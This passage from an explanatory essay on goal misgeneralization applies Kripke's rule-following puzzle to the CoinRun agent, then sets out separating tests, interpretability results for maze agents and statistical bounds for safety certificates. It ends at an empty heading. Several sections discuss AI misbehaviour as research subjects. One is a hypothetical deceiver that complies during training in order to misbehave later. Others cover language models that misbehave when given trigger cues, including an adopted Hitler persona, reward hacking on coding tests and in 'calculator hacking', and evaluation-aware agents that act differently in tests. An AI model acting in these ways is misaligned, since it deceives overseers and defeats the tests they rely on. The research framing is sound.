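According to the third answer, there was no fact about whether the CoinRun agent's goal was the coin or the right-hand end until the coin moved. The best-known argument of this type comes from Saul Kripke's book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have only ever added numbers smaller than 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A skeptic suggests that in the past you used "plus" to mean a different function, *quus*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) calls quaddition:

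x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

If you want to use the word as you always have, the skeptic says, you should answer 5.

Kripke agrees that this suggestion is crazy, but asks which fact about you refutes it. All your past answers fit both functions. You may have learned a general rule for adding, but the skeptic can reinterpret the words of the rule in the same way. The skeptic even grants you perfect memory and access to every relevant fact about your mind and behavior. If you still can't find a fact that made you mean plus, the skeptic concludes that there was none. Kripke presented the argument as Wittgenstein's work had struck him, and a note to the encyclopedia's article says he didn't endorse it.

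The CoinRun agent's two candidate goals agree on every training level, as plus and quus agree on small numbers.

A standard reply appeals to dispositions. Before anyone asked you about 68 + 57, you were disposed to answer 125, so you meant plus. Likewise, the frozen CoinRun agent was disposed to run past a moved coin before anyone moved the coin. The skeptic answers that your dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too big for you to add, so the skeptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for those. Boghossian makes a similar point in *The Rule-Following Considerations*: if you mean plus, there are infinitely many truths about how you ought to use the word.

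This answer works less well against a frozen game-playing network. The game's screen can show only a finite number of different pictures, and the network gives action probabilities for every one of them, whereas some numbers are too big for a person to add. The network's behavior therefore does far more to settle which goal it has than a person's behavior does to settle whether they mean addition, and it counts against "reach the coin".

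Kripke's second objection to the dispositional reply is that meaning concerns what you *should* say, while dispositions concern only what you will say. An agent's designers can supply the standard for what it should do, but the objection still has some force when we ask about the agent's own goal. A list of everything the agent would do doesn't show which actions are attempts to reach its goal and which are mistakes. For example, an agent that wanted the coin but could recognize it only beside a wall might do exactly the same things as one that wanted the wall.

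Kripke also rejects the argument that we should accept the plus hypothesis because it is simpler. Simplicity was a reason for attributing one goal to the CoinRun agent in both periods. But it can help us choose between two accounts of a fact only if there is a fact to describe, and the skeptic denies that there is one.

Even if the skeptic is right, the skeptic's argument, like Rajcic and Søgaard's, proves too much to support the third answer. Kripke says that if there was no fact about what you meant in the past, there can be none about what you mean now, so the agent would have no definite goal after the coin moved either.

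### The deceiver that counts as aligned

The indexed verdict implies that an agent is aligned for as long as it complies, even if it complies during training so that it can pursue its own goal afterwards. Most people would find that hard to accept, since its compliance is part of a plan to behave badly later.

A defender can reply that "aligned on the training episodes" means only that the agent behaved well in those episodes, which it did. But people who call an agent aligned usually mean that they can rely on it, and they shouldn't rely on this one.

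If the developer specifies in advance a distribution that includes both training and deployment episodes, the deceiver counts as misaligned from the start, because it misbehaves in deployment. A distribution of grid layouts wouldn't be enough, because the deceiver's grid looks the same in training and deployment. The description has to cover what the agent knows or believes about its circumstances.

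The other remedy is to add a condition about the agent's reasons. Under a strict condition, the agent is aligned on a distribution only if it behaves well there because that is what the designers wanted, or at least because it is responding to the feature they cared about. The deceiver fails, but so does the CoinRun agent if it was responding to the right-hand end of the level. The indexed verdict would then be false of the case people use to illustrate it. A lenient condition excludes only agents that behave well to avoid correction or to gain an opportunity to misbehave later. This condition suits the indexed verdict better, because the deceiver fails it and the CoinRun agent passes.

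Neither condition is behavioral if "reasons" means something inside the agent, since two agents that always act alike could have different reasons. A defender could define reasons by behavior and say that an agent complies to avoid correction if it would stop complying once it believed training was over. That definition is behavioral, but it depends on situations outside the training distribution, so it brings back the possible-inputs reading and the retrospective verdict for the deceiver. A condition on reasons can therefore solve the problem, but applying it requires looking either inside the agent or beyond the training distribution.

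### Choosing the distribution to suit the verdict

Take any policy π that behaves well in at least one situation, and let G be the set of situations in which it does:

G = {x : b(π, x) = 0}.

If D is a distribution over G alone, the policy's rate of bad behavior on D is zero, so it counts as aligned on D however small δ is. The CoinRun agent would have a perfect record on a distribution of only the test levels where it got the coin. A critic can rig the distribution the other way by including only the levels where the agent missed the coin.

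Dretske concedes that choosing channel conditions involves an "arbitrary or pragmatic element", although he thinks our ordinary concept of knowledge does too. Fodor shows how serious the problem can be with the example of a coin in his pocket, whose diameter depends on both his body temperature and the air temperature. If either temperature is held fixed, the diameter varies with the other, and he sees no grounds for saying that the diameter really represents one and that the other is a background condition. A thermometer is different because people made it to measure air temperature.

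The right distribution for judging an agent also depends on what the agent is for. If a company wants an agent for a game that always puts the coin at the right-hand end, the training levels are a sensible distribution to judge it on, but they are too narrow if the company wants the agent to collect coins wherever they are.

A developer who names the distribution before the test can't leave out situations because the agent failed in them. But the developer can still choose a narrow distribution on which the agent is almost certain to succeed. For example, a developer could have specified "levels with the coin at the right-hand end" before the CoinRun test, and the agent would have passed. Naming the distribution makes the claim's scope clear, but someone still has to check that the scope matches the intended use.

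The name itself can also be ambiguous. Suppose the developer wrote "CoinRun levels". If the developer meant levels from the program used in training, a level with the coin in the middle is outside the distribution, and the agent was aligned on that distribution. If the developer meant any level of the game, that level is inside the distribution, and the agent wasn't aligned on it. The training levels fit both readings, as your past sums fit both plus and quus. The developer can avoid most of this ambiguity by listing what may vary and what must stay fixed, as a manufacturer might state the range of pressures in which a thermometer works. But nobody can list a fixed feature they haven't noticed, and that feature may be the one that changes.

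Requiring an aligned agent to act for the right reasons helps here only if the requirement is strict. The CoinRun agent would fail a strict requirement even on the narrowest set of training levels, because it seems to have been guided by the end of the level rather than the coin. It would pass a lenient one, since it wasn't hiding anything.

### No warning of what comes next

Knowing that an agent is aligned on one distribution isn't enough to predict how it will behave outside that distribution. A developer who knows only that the CoinRun agent is aligned when the coin is at the right end of the level can't tell whether it will find a coin placed elsewhere, wander about, or run past the coin.

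This is less of a disadvantage than it seems. The retrospective verdict is usually reached after the failure, when a warning is no longer useful. Reaching it earlier would require testing how the agent behaves in other situations, and those same tests would let a supporter of the indexed verdict say where the agent is misaligned.

The wording can still do harm. "It was aligned until March" suggests that the agent changed in March, so a developer might waste time looking for a fault in a network that hadn't changed. Worse, people may forget the index and remember only "aligned". Someone told that the agent was misaligned all along at least has a reason to check its earlier decisions.

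If the developer has named the distribution in advance, a monitor can check whether new situations fall within it and alert someone when they don't, before the agent has done anything wrong. For CoinRun, a program that checked the coin's position would have sent an alert on the first test level with a moved coin. The alert would have shown that the agent's earlier record no longer applied, though not that the agent would run past the coin. A monitor that checked only the layout of the grid would never send an alert for the deceiver, because the layout doesn't change when training ends.

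## Test which goal the agent had before the shift

Supporters of either verdict can use tests of how an agent would have behaved in situations it had not yet met. Anyone who still has the old weights can run such tests, even after a failure, in five steps:

1. Save the weights from before the shift, along with any notes the agent could read.
2. List the goals that fit the agent's behavior in training.
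3. Build separating tests, which are situations where those goals call for different actions.
4. Run the saved agent in these tests many times, and record where it went as well as what it missed.
5. Compare its behavior with evidence from inside the network.

Retraining an agent by the same method is no substitute for saving its weights, because the new agent may have different preferences. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 maze agents. Equally capable agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the training levels, could prefer different objects in a new situation.

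Recording where the agent went matters because an agent that can no longer play will also miss the coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked how their maze agents did on levels where the intended and proxy goals agree. On levels where the goals differ, they also scored the agents by the proxy goal, a score they had never used in training. The proxy score rose as the true score fell, which suggests that agents with a low true score were competently pursuing the proxy. They couldn't easily define a proxy score for the keys-and-chests game, so they counted the keys an agent carried. No test level had more than three chests within reach, so an agent with more than three keys was probably overvaluing keys.

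### Calculating the odds

Suppose an investigator thinks at first that the CoinRun agent is equally likely to be seeking the coin or the right-hand end. Each test result changes the odds by the same rule:

new odds = old odds × Pr(result, if it seeks the end) / Pr(result, if it seeks the coin).

On an ordinary level, the agent would make the same run under either goal, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If the odds start even, they are still even after ten thousand such levels.

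Suppose, for illustration, that when the coin has moved, an end-seeker misses it 80% of the time and a coin-seeker 5% of the time. A single miss multiplies the odds that the agent seeks the end by 0.80/0.05 = 16, which raises the probability from 50% to 16/17, or 94%. A second miss raises the odds to 256 to 1, a probability of 99.6%. If the agent had instead collected the coin on the first test level, the odds would have been multiplied by 0.20/0.95, and the probability would have fallen to about 17%.

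An investigator can therefore learn more from two levels with the coin moved than from ten thousand ordinary levels, but only if the two levels differ enough to count as separate evidence. A network with frozen weights will do nearly the same thing in two nearly identical levels, so seeing the agent miss the coin a second time would add little evidence.

The result also depends on how often an end-seeker gets the coin by accident. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured such accidents by placing an invisible object in their mazes, and an agent heading for something else stepped on it about 20% of the time. In the 2023 repetition of the CoinRun experiment, the baseline agent got the coin in 55.5% of levels. If an end-seeker got the coin that often, one miss would raise the probability of end-seeking to 90% instead of 94%. Test levels give stronger evidence when the route to the coin leads well away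 from the route to the end.

The calculation compares only the goals on the list, so it will favor one even if both are wrong. If the agent misses 40 coins in 100 levels, for example, the calculation favors end-seeking by more than 30 million to one, even though an end-seeker should have missed about 80. An investigator therefore has to check that the favored goal predicts the results well, not just better than the other goal.

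Some hypotheses also can't be told apart, however many coins the investigator moves. A third possible agent seeks the coin when the coin is next to the end wall and otherwise runs right. It misses moved coins as often as the end-seeker does. If all three hypotheses start out equally likely, two misses leave the coin-seeker at 0.2% and each of the other two at 49.9%.

### Inferring a goal from a path

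Langosco and colleagues give a general formula for this kind of inference. If τ is the path an agent takes and R is a possible goal, expressed as a reward function, then

η_agt(R | τ) ∝ p_agt(τ | R) × η_agt(R).

The last term is how plausible the goal was before anyone saw the path, and the term before it is the probability that an agent pursuing that goal would take the path. A common choice makes this probability, p_agt(τ | R), proportional to exp(R(τ)), so one more unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. Another choice is to train agents on each candidate goal and count how often they take the path, but that takes too much computation to be practical.

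The probabilities that Langosco and colleagues calculated for their grid paths show whether a path looks like the pursuit of some goal, but not which one. Each calculation adds up the probability of a path over all possible goals. The policy that walked to the target's old square scored 0.9999, and so did a policy that found the target wherever it was. To identify the goal, an investigator has to compare the separate terms of the sum.

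### Two proxies in the CoinRun agent

The CoinRun agent's habit of running to the end fits at least two proxy goals, "move right" and "move to the wall". To separate them, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. An agent with the second goal should have stopped at the wall or come back after passing through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. If it had even a 3% chance of stopping each time, it would have had only about a 3% chance of passing through all 114 times.

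The researchers found a different preference in the same agent's *critic*, the component that estimates how much reward the agent can expect from its current position. During training, these estimates help determine which actions the *actor*, the component that chooses actions, becomes more likely to take. The researchers compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

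They also measured how strongly each pixel affected the critic's estimate. The end wall affected it at least as much as the coin did, although the coin may still have had some effect. In a typical run with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin would have been in training, but the actor kept going.

So the critic had learned to value being at the wall, and the actor had learned to move right. Only the actor chooses actions, so its proxy explains the behavior. An investigator who had looked only at the critic would have found real evidence inside the network but wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall. A critic might also learn exactly what the designers wanted while the actor it helped to train learned something else.

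### Color, shape or something else

Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent on yellow diagonal lines. When the agent then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem. This suggests that it had learned to seek yellow things.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the test's software shrinks each picture before the agent receives it, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. The agent may sometimes have chosen the gem because it could not see the line. They built a simpler maze with pure colors and shapes that remained visible, and trained 100 agents in it. Most still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference.

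With a green line in place of the red one, many of the agents chose the line. The way the agents receive color may explain this choice, which a preference for yellow does not. Each picture reaches the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow has high values in both the red and green grids. An agent can find a yellow line using either grid. If it has learned to use the green one, it will notice a green line but may miss a red one.

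To check this, the researchers trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between these lines predicted much of its choice between the yellow gem and the red line (R² = 0.56), but left a good deal unexplained. One agent preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape after all.

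Many agents were therefore probably best described as seeking "things that are bright in this grid", a goal missing from the original list of yellow things and diagonal lines. Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that their maze may be too simple for agents to learn more meaningful features. Brown and Young found that shape usually influenced their maze agents more than color did, and that crosses had the strongest effect. Investigators can't assume a preference found in one kind of agent will hold for another.

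### A maze agent that often went for the cheese

Langosco and colleagues also trained maze agents to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. When the cheese was moved, the agents went to the corner anyway. In other versions, the cheese could appear anywhere within a square region around the corner, and the agents still relied on location until the region was quite large.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of these agents, which was trained on mazes with the cheese in the top right 5×5 squares. They tested it in mazes where the cheese was outside this region and the agent had to choose between a path to the cheese and a path to the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of 5,239 runs, so neither "go to the corner" nor "go to the cheese" describes this agent well.

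The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was nearby or close to the corner, as the cheese had been in training. The straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, together with the walking and straight-line distances from the choice point to the cheese, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would get the cheese. Always guessing that it would was right 71.4% of the time.

The researchers then looked for where the network tracks the cheese's position. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of numbers, and 11 of these seemed to track where the cheese was. They tested this by replacing the numbers in these channels with numbers from another maze. The agent's most likely action at the choice point changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels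 therefore affect the agent mostly, but not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

Changing just one of the 32,768 numbers at this stage often sent the agent to another part of the maze. But the researchers could not send it everywhere, and moving the real cheese had a stronger effect than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network probably track the cheese too. The channels might also represent only the cheese's location, not a desire for it. The edits still show that the agent uses the cheese's location, which rules out an agent that seeks only the corner.

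The team's online account, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, reports that they at first misunderstood the agent's goals. They had expected it to have one goal for the cheese and one for the corner, and had dismissed runs that fit neither as exceptions. They later concluded that its goals were richer than any combination of the two, and in some mazes it went to neither place.

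A student project on the same network, *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, examined the network's last convolutional layer, where many channels seem to represent directions such as "go up" and "go right". When the cheese was in the 5×5 region, following these channels led to the cheese, but when it was outside, they often pointed toward the corner instead. This is consistent with an agent that used the cheese's position in training. Using it would have helped, because the cheese could be on any free square in the region, and an agent that always went to the corner would often have missed it.

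### Goals between the intended one and the proxy

*Goal Misgeneralization* compares the Monster Gridworld agent, trained on 25-step attempts, with agents trained on longer attempts and one that moved at random, to see where its goal fell between the intended goal and the proxy. The results are averages over 100 runs of 200 steps each. Any agent will walk over some shields by accident, and the random agent shows roughly how many. Once the monsters were gone, the agents trained on longer attempts collected shields at about that rate. The agent trained on 25-step attempts collected more, but fewer than expected if it always preferred shields to apples.

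We can't tell from these totals why the agent fell in between. It may have always valued both objects, or it may have pursued shields in some situations and apples in others. Another test could offer it one apple and one shield at various distances, with no monsters present, to see what its choices depend on.

Brown and Young ran a test of roughly this kind. They gave each object a score for each agent, and modeled the probability that the agent would choose object A over object B as

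σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Each agent made 100 attempts at each pair of objects. If two objects have equal scores, the predicted probability of choosing either one is 50%, and if one leads by 2, the probability of choosing it is about 88%. A few scores predicted most of the choices, so these agents seem to have had a stable order of preference instead of one goal.

The scores also depended on an agent's training history. If two stages of training rewarded the same feature, such as a cross shape, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about whatever was new in the second stage. Reversing the order of the stages could change its final preferences considerably. Brown and Young developed a model that predicts preferences from the sequence of training tasks. An investigator with a good model of this kind would not have to start by treating the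 candidate goals as equally likely.

### Looking for goals inside a network

Behavior alone often can't separate a wrong goal from a wrong belief. The agent that recognizes coins only beside a wall would run past a moved coin because it doesn't detect it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses this problem in a language model that navigates grids. The researchers trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to reconstruct the model's map of the grid. They then checked whether its moves made sense given that map, even if the map was wrong. For CoinRun, an investigator could check whether the network registers a moved coin. If it does and the agent still runs past, poor recognition is a less likely explanation.

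Rajcic and Søgaard tried to read goals directly from weights. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, but the classifiers failed. Rajcic and Søgaard attribute the failure to *multiple realizability*: many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. Yet feeding a few inputs to one of these networks should reveal which task it had learned. So the experiment shows that raw weights are a bad place to look for a task, even when a network has learned one.

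Internal activity has been better evidence of a model's goal. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, gave a programming model lists of two to four subtasks to carry out in order. The output of 122 *attention heads*, components that carry information from earlier text to the current position, indicated what the model would do next. The researchers fed this output into a second run of the same model and asked it to describe the operation in progress. More than 90% of the descriptions were accurate, even when the researchers took the output three *tokens* (word fragments) before the code for that operation began.

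They then inserted the same output into a program in another language, and the model usually carried out the original operation in the new language. In another experiment, they gave 250 heads one task description and the rest of the model a different one. The model carried out the subtask described to the 250 heads about 94% of the time. These results show that the heads influence what the model does rather than just reflecting it.

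The model repeatedly reread the task description, compared it with the code so far and worked out what remained. It seemed to derive its goal each time rather than form it once and carry it forward. The goal such a model had before the shift may therefore be one it derived from its earlier instructions. The lasting feature of the weights would be the way the model derives goals, which supports attributing a goal to a model only in a given context.

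The method is less reliable when nobody has stated the goal. On 39 tasks in which the model had to infer a rule from examples, the descriptions were right only 36% of the time. Sen Sharma and colleagues also tried it on a model trained to give risky financial advice. Just before the model answered a user fed up with their husband, the readout was about recommending drastic action, and the original model's was more benign. The example is interesting, but it does not yet amount to a measurement of hidden goals.

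Other internal signs may appear before bad behavior becomes common. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, studied models trained on programming tasks with tests that they could cheat. Even while a model still rarely cheated, its ability to tell when the tests would accept incorrect code predicted when it would start cheating regularly and how badly. The reward in these experiments was flawed, so this is not goal misgeneralization, and the weights were still changing. But the result suggests that saving weights from several points in training could help to date a change.

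### Language models that misbehave on cue

Language models can respond to so many situations that the right separating test may be hard to find. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained further on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, also begins to misbehave in unrelated conversations. To prevent this, developers can mix the bad examples with harmless ones, train on harmless examples afterwards, or add an instruction during training that makes the bad behavior appropriate.

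All these measures made the models look much better on standard questions. The researchers then added cues that resembled the training data:

| Training | Misaligned answers without the cue | Cue | Misaligned answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes | 0% | A question about the sea or fishing | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| GPT-4o: 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | Below 0.4% | An instruction to answer as a Python string | 22.3% |
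| GPT-4.1: the same mixture | Below 2.1% | The same | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o: insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Near 0% | The same | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1: insecure code that users requested for teaching | Near 0% | A note that the answer is for a class | 7.1% |

The misbehavior went well beyond the training examples. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code for teaching generated the claim that women belong in the kitchen when a question about gender roles came with a note about legitimate purposes.

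Someone who didn't know the training data would have little chance of guessing some cues. In one experiment, models were trained to answer questions as Hitler would when given the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of them nearly always gave their name as Hitler with that instruction and almost never did without it. An instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters also triggered the persona in many cases.

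Some training methods reduced the problem. In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions while instructing it to do so. When they later repeated the instruction, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time if it had been trained on its own wrong answers, and 21.6% if it had been trained on another model's. Including written reasoning in the training examples also helped, cutting the rate from 18.4% to 3.1% in a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1.

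Unlike the CoinRun agent, these language models had bad behavior in their training data, so they are not cases of goal misgeneralization. Adding a cue also brings them closer to their training data, whereas moving the coin took the CoinRun agent away from its training levels. The standard questions were the unfamiliar situation, and the models happened to behave well there, so testing only unfamiliar situations would miss this kind of failure.

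### How strong the evidence has to be

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers studying humanlike misbehavior in AI often claim more than they have established. They distinguish evidence about what a model does, what effects its behavior has, and what causes that behavior. Observing that the agent ran past 80 of 100 moved coins provides evidence about its behavior. To establish that it was seeking the end of the level all along, which is a claim about causes, researchers need interventions that could have shown the claim to be false.

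Measurements of misalignment can be unreliable. Most studies of emergent misalignment use another language model to judge the answers. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers with different judges and slightly different cutoffs, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A small Llama model trained on harmless but unusual material, such as unpopular tastes in art, gave misaligned answers 5.88% of the time. Probes for deception also gave many false alarms when a model's output was sarcastic or recited someone else's lie.

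Dubiński and colleagues' larger results hold up fairly well against this criticism. They compared the same models with and without a cue, so the choice of judge is unlikely to explain a jump from below 0.4% to 22.3%. They also tested models trained on secure code, whose rates stayed near zero even with the teaching note. The rise to 0.41% after training on harmless chats is much less certain. The standard test has only eight questions, so all of these percentages are a poor guide to how often a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

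### A settled proxy, a mixture or no settled goal

An agent with a settled proxy should make the same choice in every test that distinguishes the proxy from other candidate goals. The CoinRun actor comes closest to this. It generally ran past moved coins, and whenever it reached the permeable wall, it went through. But the critic had settled on something else, so "settled" describes the agent's behavior, not its whole network.

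A mixture should produce choices that vary from test to test but remain predictable. The maze agent that often went for the cheese fits this pattern, as do Brown and Young's agents. The Monster Gridworld agent probably does too. Dubiński and colleagues' models switched between two patterns of behavior depending on a cue, so a single average rate would describe them badly.

An agent with no settled goal should remain unpredictable even after investigators have tried many explanations for its choices. None of these experiments clearly shows such unpredictability. Some of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents were indifferent between a yellow gem and a red line, but both objects are bright in the red grid, so the goal of seeking bright red values could explain that indifference. The differences between their agents show that the training procedure did not determine the goal, but any particular agent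 could still have had one.

### What a separating test cannot show

Every level with a moved coin is a distribution shift. Running the saved weights on such a level shows what the agent would have done there before the failure. That is enough for the weak retrospective verdict, but it doesn't show what guided the agent on ordinary levels, where it may have been seeking the coin beside the wall. A language model may also behave differently because it recognizes the test.

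An investigator can reduce the problem by testing on levels as close to the training levels as possible. For the maze agent, they can move the cheese within the 5×5 region without leaving the training distribution. This isn't possible in CoinRun, because the coin was always in the same place relative to the wall during training.

An investigator could also leave the level unchanged and edit the network's internal activity. On an ordinary CoinRun level, they could find the activity that tracks the coin and replace it with activity from a level without one. If the agent then hesitated or went astray, the coin had probably been guiding it, which would count against the strong retrospective verdict. But the agent might also go astray just because the edit put the network in a state that never occurs in training. If the agent ran exactly as before, the coin might still have been guiding it by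 another route. Sen Sharma and colleagues found such backup routes in their programming model, which worked almost normally after they cut 122 goal-carrying heads off from the task and began to fail badly only when they cut off 250.

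## Write a certificate that the observed data can support

Developers usually have to decide whether to release an agent before anyone has traced the routes inside its network. By then they have a test record, often with no failures. A short calculation shows exactly how much a clean record proves.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a developer draws n new levels at random from the program that made the CoinRun training levels, and the agent collects the coin in all of them. Let p be the agent's true failure rate on levels of this kind. If the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The developer can rule out any p that would make this chance smaller than 5%, which leaves

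(1 − p)^n ≥ 0.05, or p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When n is large, the right-hand side is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. After 3,000 clean trials, the developer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate on such levels is at most about 0.1%.

The 95% describes the method, not this particular agent. An agent that fails more than 0.1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 levels without a failure. The probability that this agent fails less often than that also depends on what the developer knew beforehand. In practice the difference may be small. A developer who initially considered every failure rate between 0 and 1 equally likely would end up 95% sure of almost exactly the same bound.

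To get the bound down to one failure in a million, the developer needs about three million trials without a failure. A few failures raise the bound less than one might expect. With one failure in 3,000 trials it rises to about 0.16%, and with two, to about 0.21%.

The trials have to be independent, and near copies are not. If the 3,000 levels are really 30 levels with 100 trivial variations of each, the developer has closer to 30 trials, for which the bound is 9.5%. Levels from the training set don't count, because training has adjusted the agent to them.

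Choosing among agents also makes the calculation inaccurate. Suppose a developer trains 20 agents, each with a true failure rate of 0.1%. Each has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 levels without a failure, so the chance that at least one does is about 64%. If the developer releases that agent and reports only its record, the 95% figure no longer holds. The same thing happens when a developer retrains an agent after every failed test until it passes. The developer can fix this by testing the chosen agent again on fresh levels.

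### When use differs from testing

All of this concerns the distribution that the test levels came from. Let q be the share of situations in use that lie outside the tested range, and assume that the rest occur in the same proportions as in the test. In the worst case the agent fails in every situation outside the range, so

failure rate in use ≤ (1 − q)p + q.

With p at 0.1% and q at 1%, the bound is about 1.1%. A million more clean levels would shrink the first term almost to zero, but the bound could not fall below 1%, because those levels would provide no information about the other situations.

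A developer can sometimes measure q. If 3,000 randomly chosen levels from actual use all have the coin at the right-hand end, the same method gives a bound on how common other levels are. To be 95% sure of both bounds together, the developer can calculate each at 97.5% confidence. The bounds are then about 0.12% each for p and q, or roughly 0.25% in total. But this works only for features the developer thought to check.

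Another bound applies when every situation in use also occurred in testing, but with a different frequency. Let T(x) be the probability of situation x in testing, U(x) its probability in use, and f(x) the chance that the agent fails in it. If no situation is more than w times as common in use as in testing, then U(x) ≤ w × T(x) for every x, and

failure rate in use = Σ U(x) f(x) ≤ w × Σ T(x) f(x) = w × p.

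For example, if levels with wide gaps made up 2% of the test and make up 10% of use, then w is 5 and a bound of 0.1% becomes 0.5%. The true failure rate will usually be lower, since it reaches the bound only if all the agent's failures are on levels with wide gaps.

If a situation occurs in use but never occurred in testing, T(x) is zero and no w is large enough. The test results then give no bound unless the developer knows from some other source how rare the new situations are. For example, testing the CoinRun agent on more levels like those in training, however many, could not put a bound on how often it would miss a moved coin.

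A little variety in the test would have been enough to expose the agent's failure. Suppose the coin had been moved in 30 of the 3,000 levels. In the 2023 repetition of the experiment, the agent missed the coin in about 41% of such levels, so its chance of collecting all 30 coins would have been 0.59^30, or less than one in seven million. If an agent did pass, the test would still give some bound on its failure rate after quite a large shift. If half the levels in use had moved coins, w would be 50 and the bound would be 5%.

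### Tests taken from real use

Developers can keep w close to 1 by taking their test situations from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. Automated graders checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, then checked real conversations with the new model for the same kinds after its release.

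Over three releases, the forecast rates and the actual rates were strongly correlated (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale), and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases, while tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before predicted it correctly in only 7. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming it would misbehave as often as its predecessor, partly because many of the rates barely changed.

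Williams and colleagues made one forecast that was far too low, for a behavior they call calculator hacking, a way of gaming the training reward. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2. The error came mainly from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as how software tools responded, rather than from the old conversations. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. A "situation" in the formulas above therefore has to include everything that reaches the model, not just what the user types.

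Even the higher rate is too low for a small test to detect reliably. A model that misbehaves in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies has about a 35% chance of producing 3,000 replies without misbehaving.

### What no test of behavior can identify

These bounds apply to how often an agent fails. A developer may also want to know what kind of agent passed the test. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves a theorem about when the developer cannot learn this from the agent's behavior.

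The theorem uses the following definitions. A *history* is a finite sequence of inputs and actions. An *evaluation regime* E is a finite test procedure, and H_E is the finite set of histories that an evaluator can observe under it. An *alignment hypothesis* θ specifies how the agent behaves after every possible history, and may attribute this behavior to the agent's goals. It gives a policy π_θ(a | h, z), the probability of action a after history h when the agent also has information z about its circumstances. An agent is *evaluation-aware* if its policy depends on a signal that carries any information about the test regime, even if the agent doesn't understand that it is in a test.

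Two hypotheses are *behaviorally equivalent* under E if they give every possible set of test results the same probability. A hypothesis is *verifiable* under E if no other hypothesis is equivalent to it. The theorem then makes three assumptions:

- The evaluator observes behavior only on the finite set H_E.
- The hypotheses under consideration include some whose policies depend on z.
- Two different hypotheses agree throughout H_E but differ on other histories.

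It concludes that no behavioral test using E can distinguish those two hypotheses. Santos-Grueiro proves this by writing the probability of a history as the product of the input probabilities, which the test procedure determines, and the agent's action probabilities. Both hypotheses give the same action probabilities throughout H_E, so the products are equal. Each possible result therefore has the same probability under both hypotheses, and no rule for interpreting the results can do better than guessing.

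The third assumption contains most of the conclusion. The proof doesn't use the second, and the CoinRun agent shows why it isn't needed. "Reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" agree on every ordinary level, although there is no evidence that the network can recognize a test. The theorem is therefore less surprising than it first looks, but it does show how a claim about p differs from a claim about which hypothesis is true. More trials of the same sort keep lowering the bound on p without making the two hypotheses any easier to tell apart.

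Santos-Grueiro illustrates the point with a simulated 10-by-10 grid containing lava. In the test layouts, blue guardrails always surround a bridge. In use, the guardrails are there only half the time, though the lava is just as deadly. One agent always avoids the lava. Another takes the safe path when it sees plenty of guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. In 100,000 test runs, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the other failed 0.008%. In use, the rates rose to 0.024% and 48.381%.

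An evaluator who saw only the second agent's test runs could have correctly certified a failure rate below 0.015% on the test layouts. Half the layouts in use were outside the tested range, so the formula for a shift gives a worst-case failure rate of about 50%, and the agent came close to it.

### How much a small clue allows

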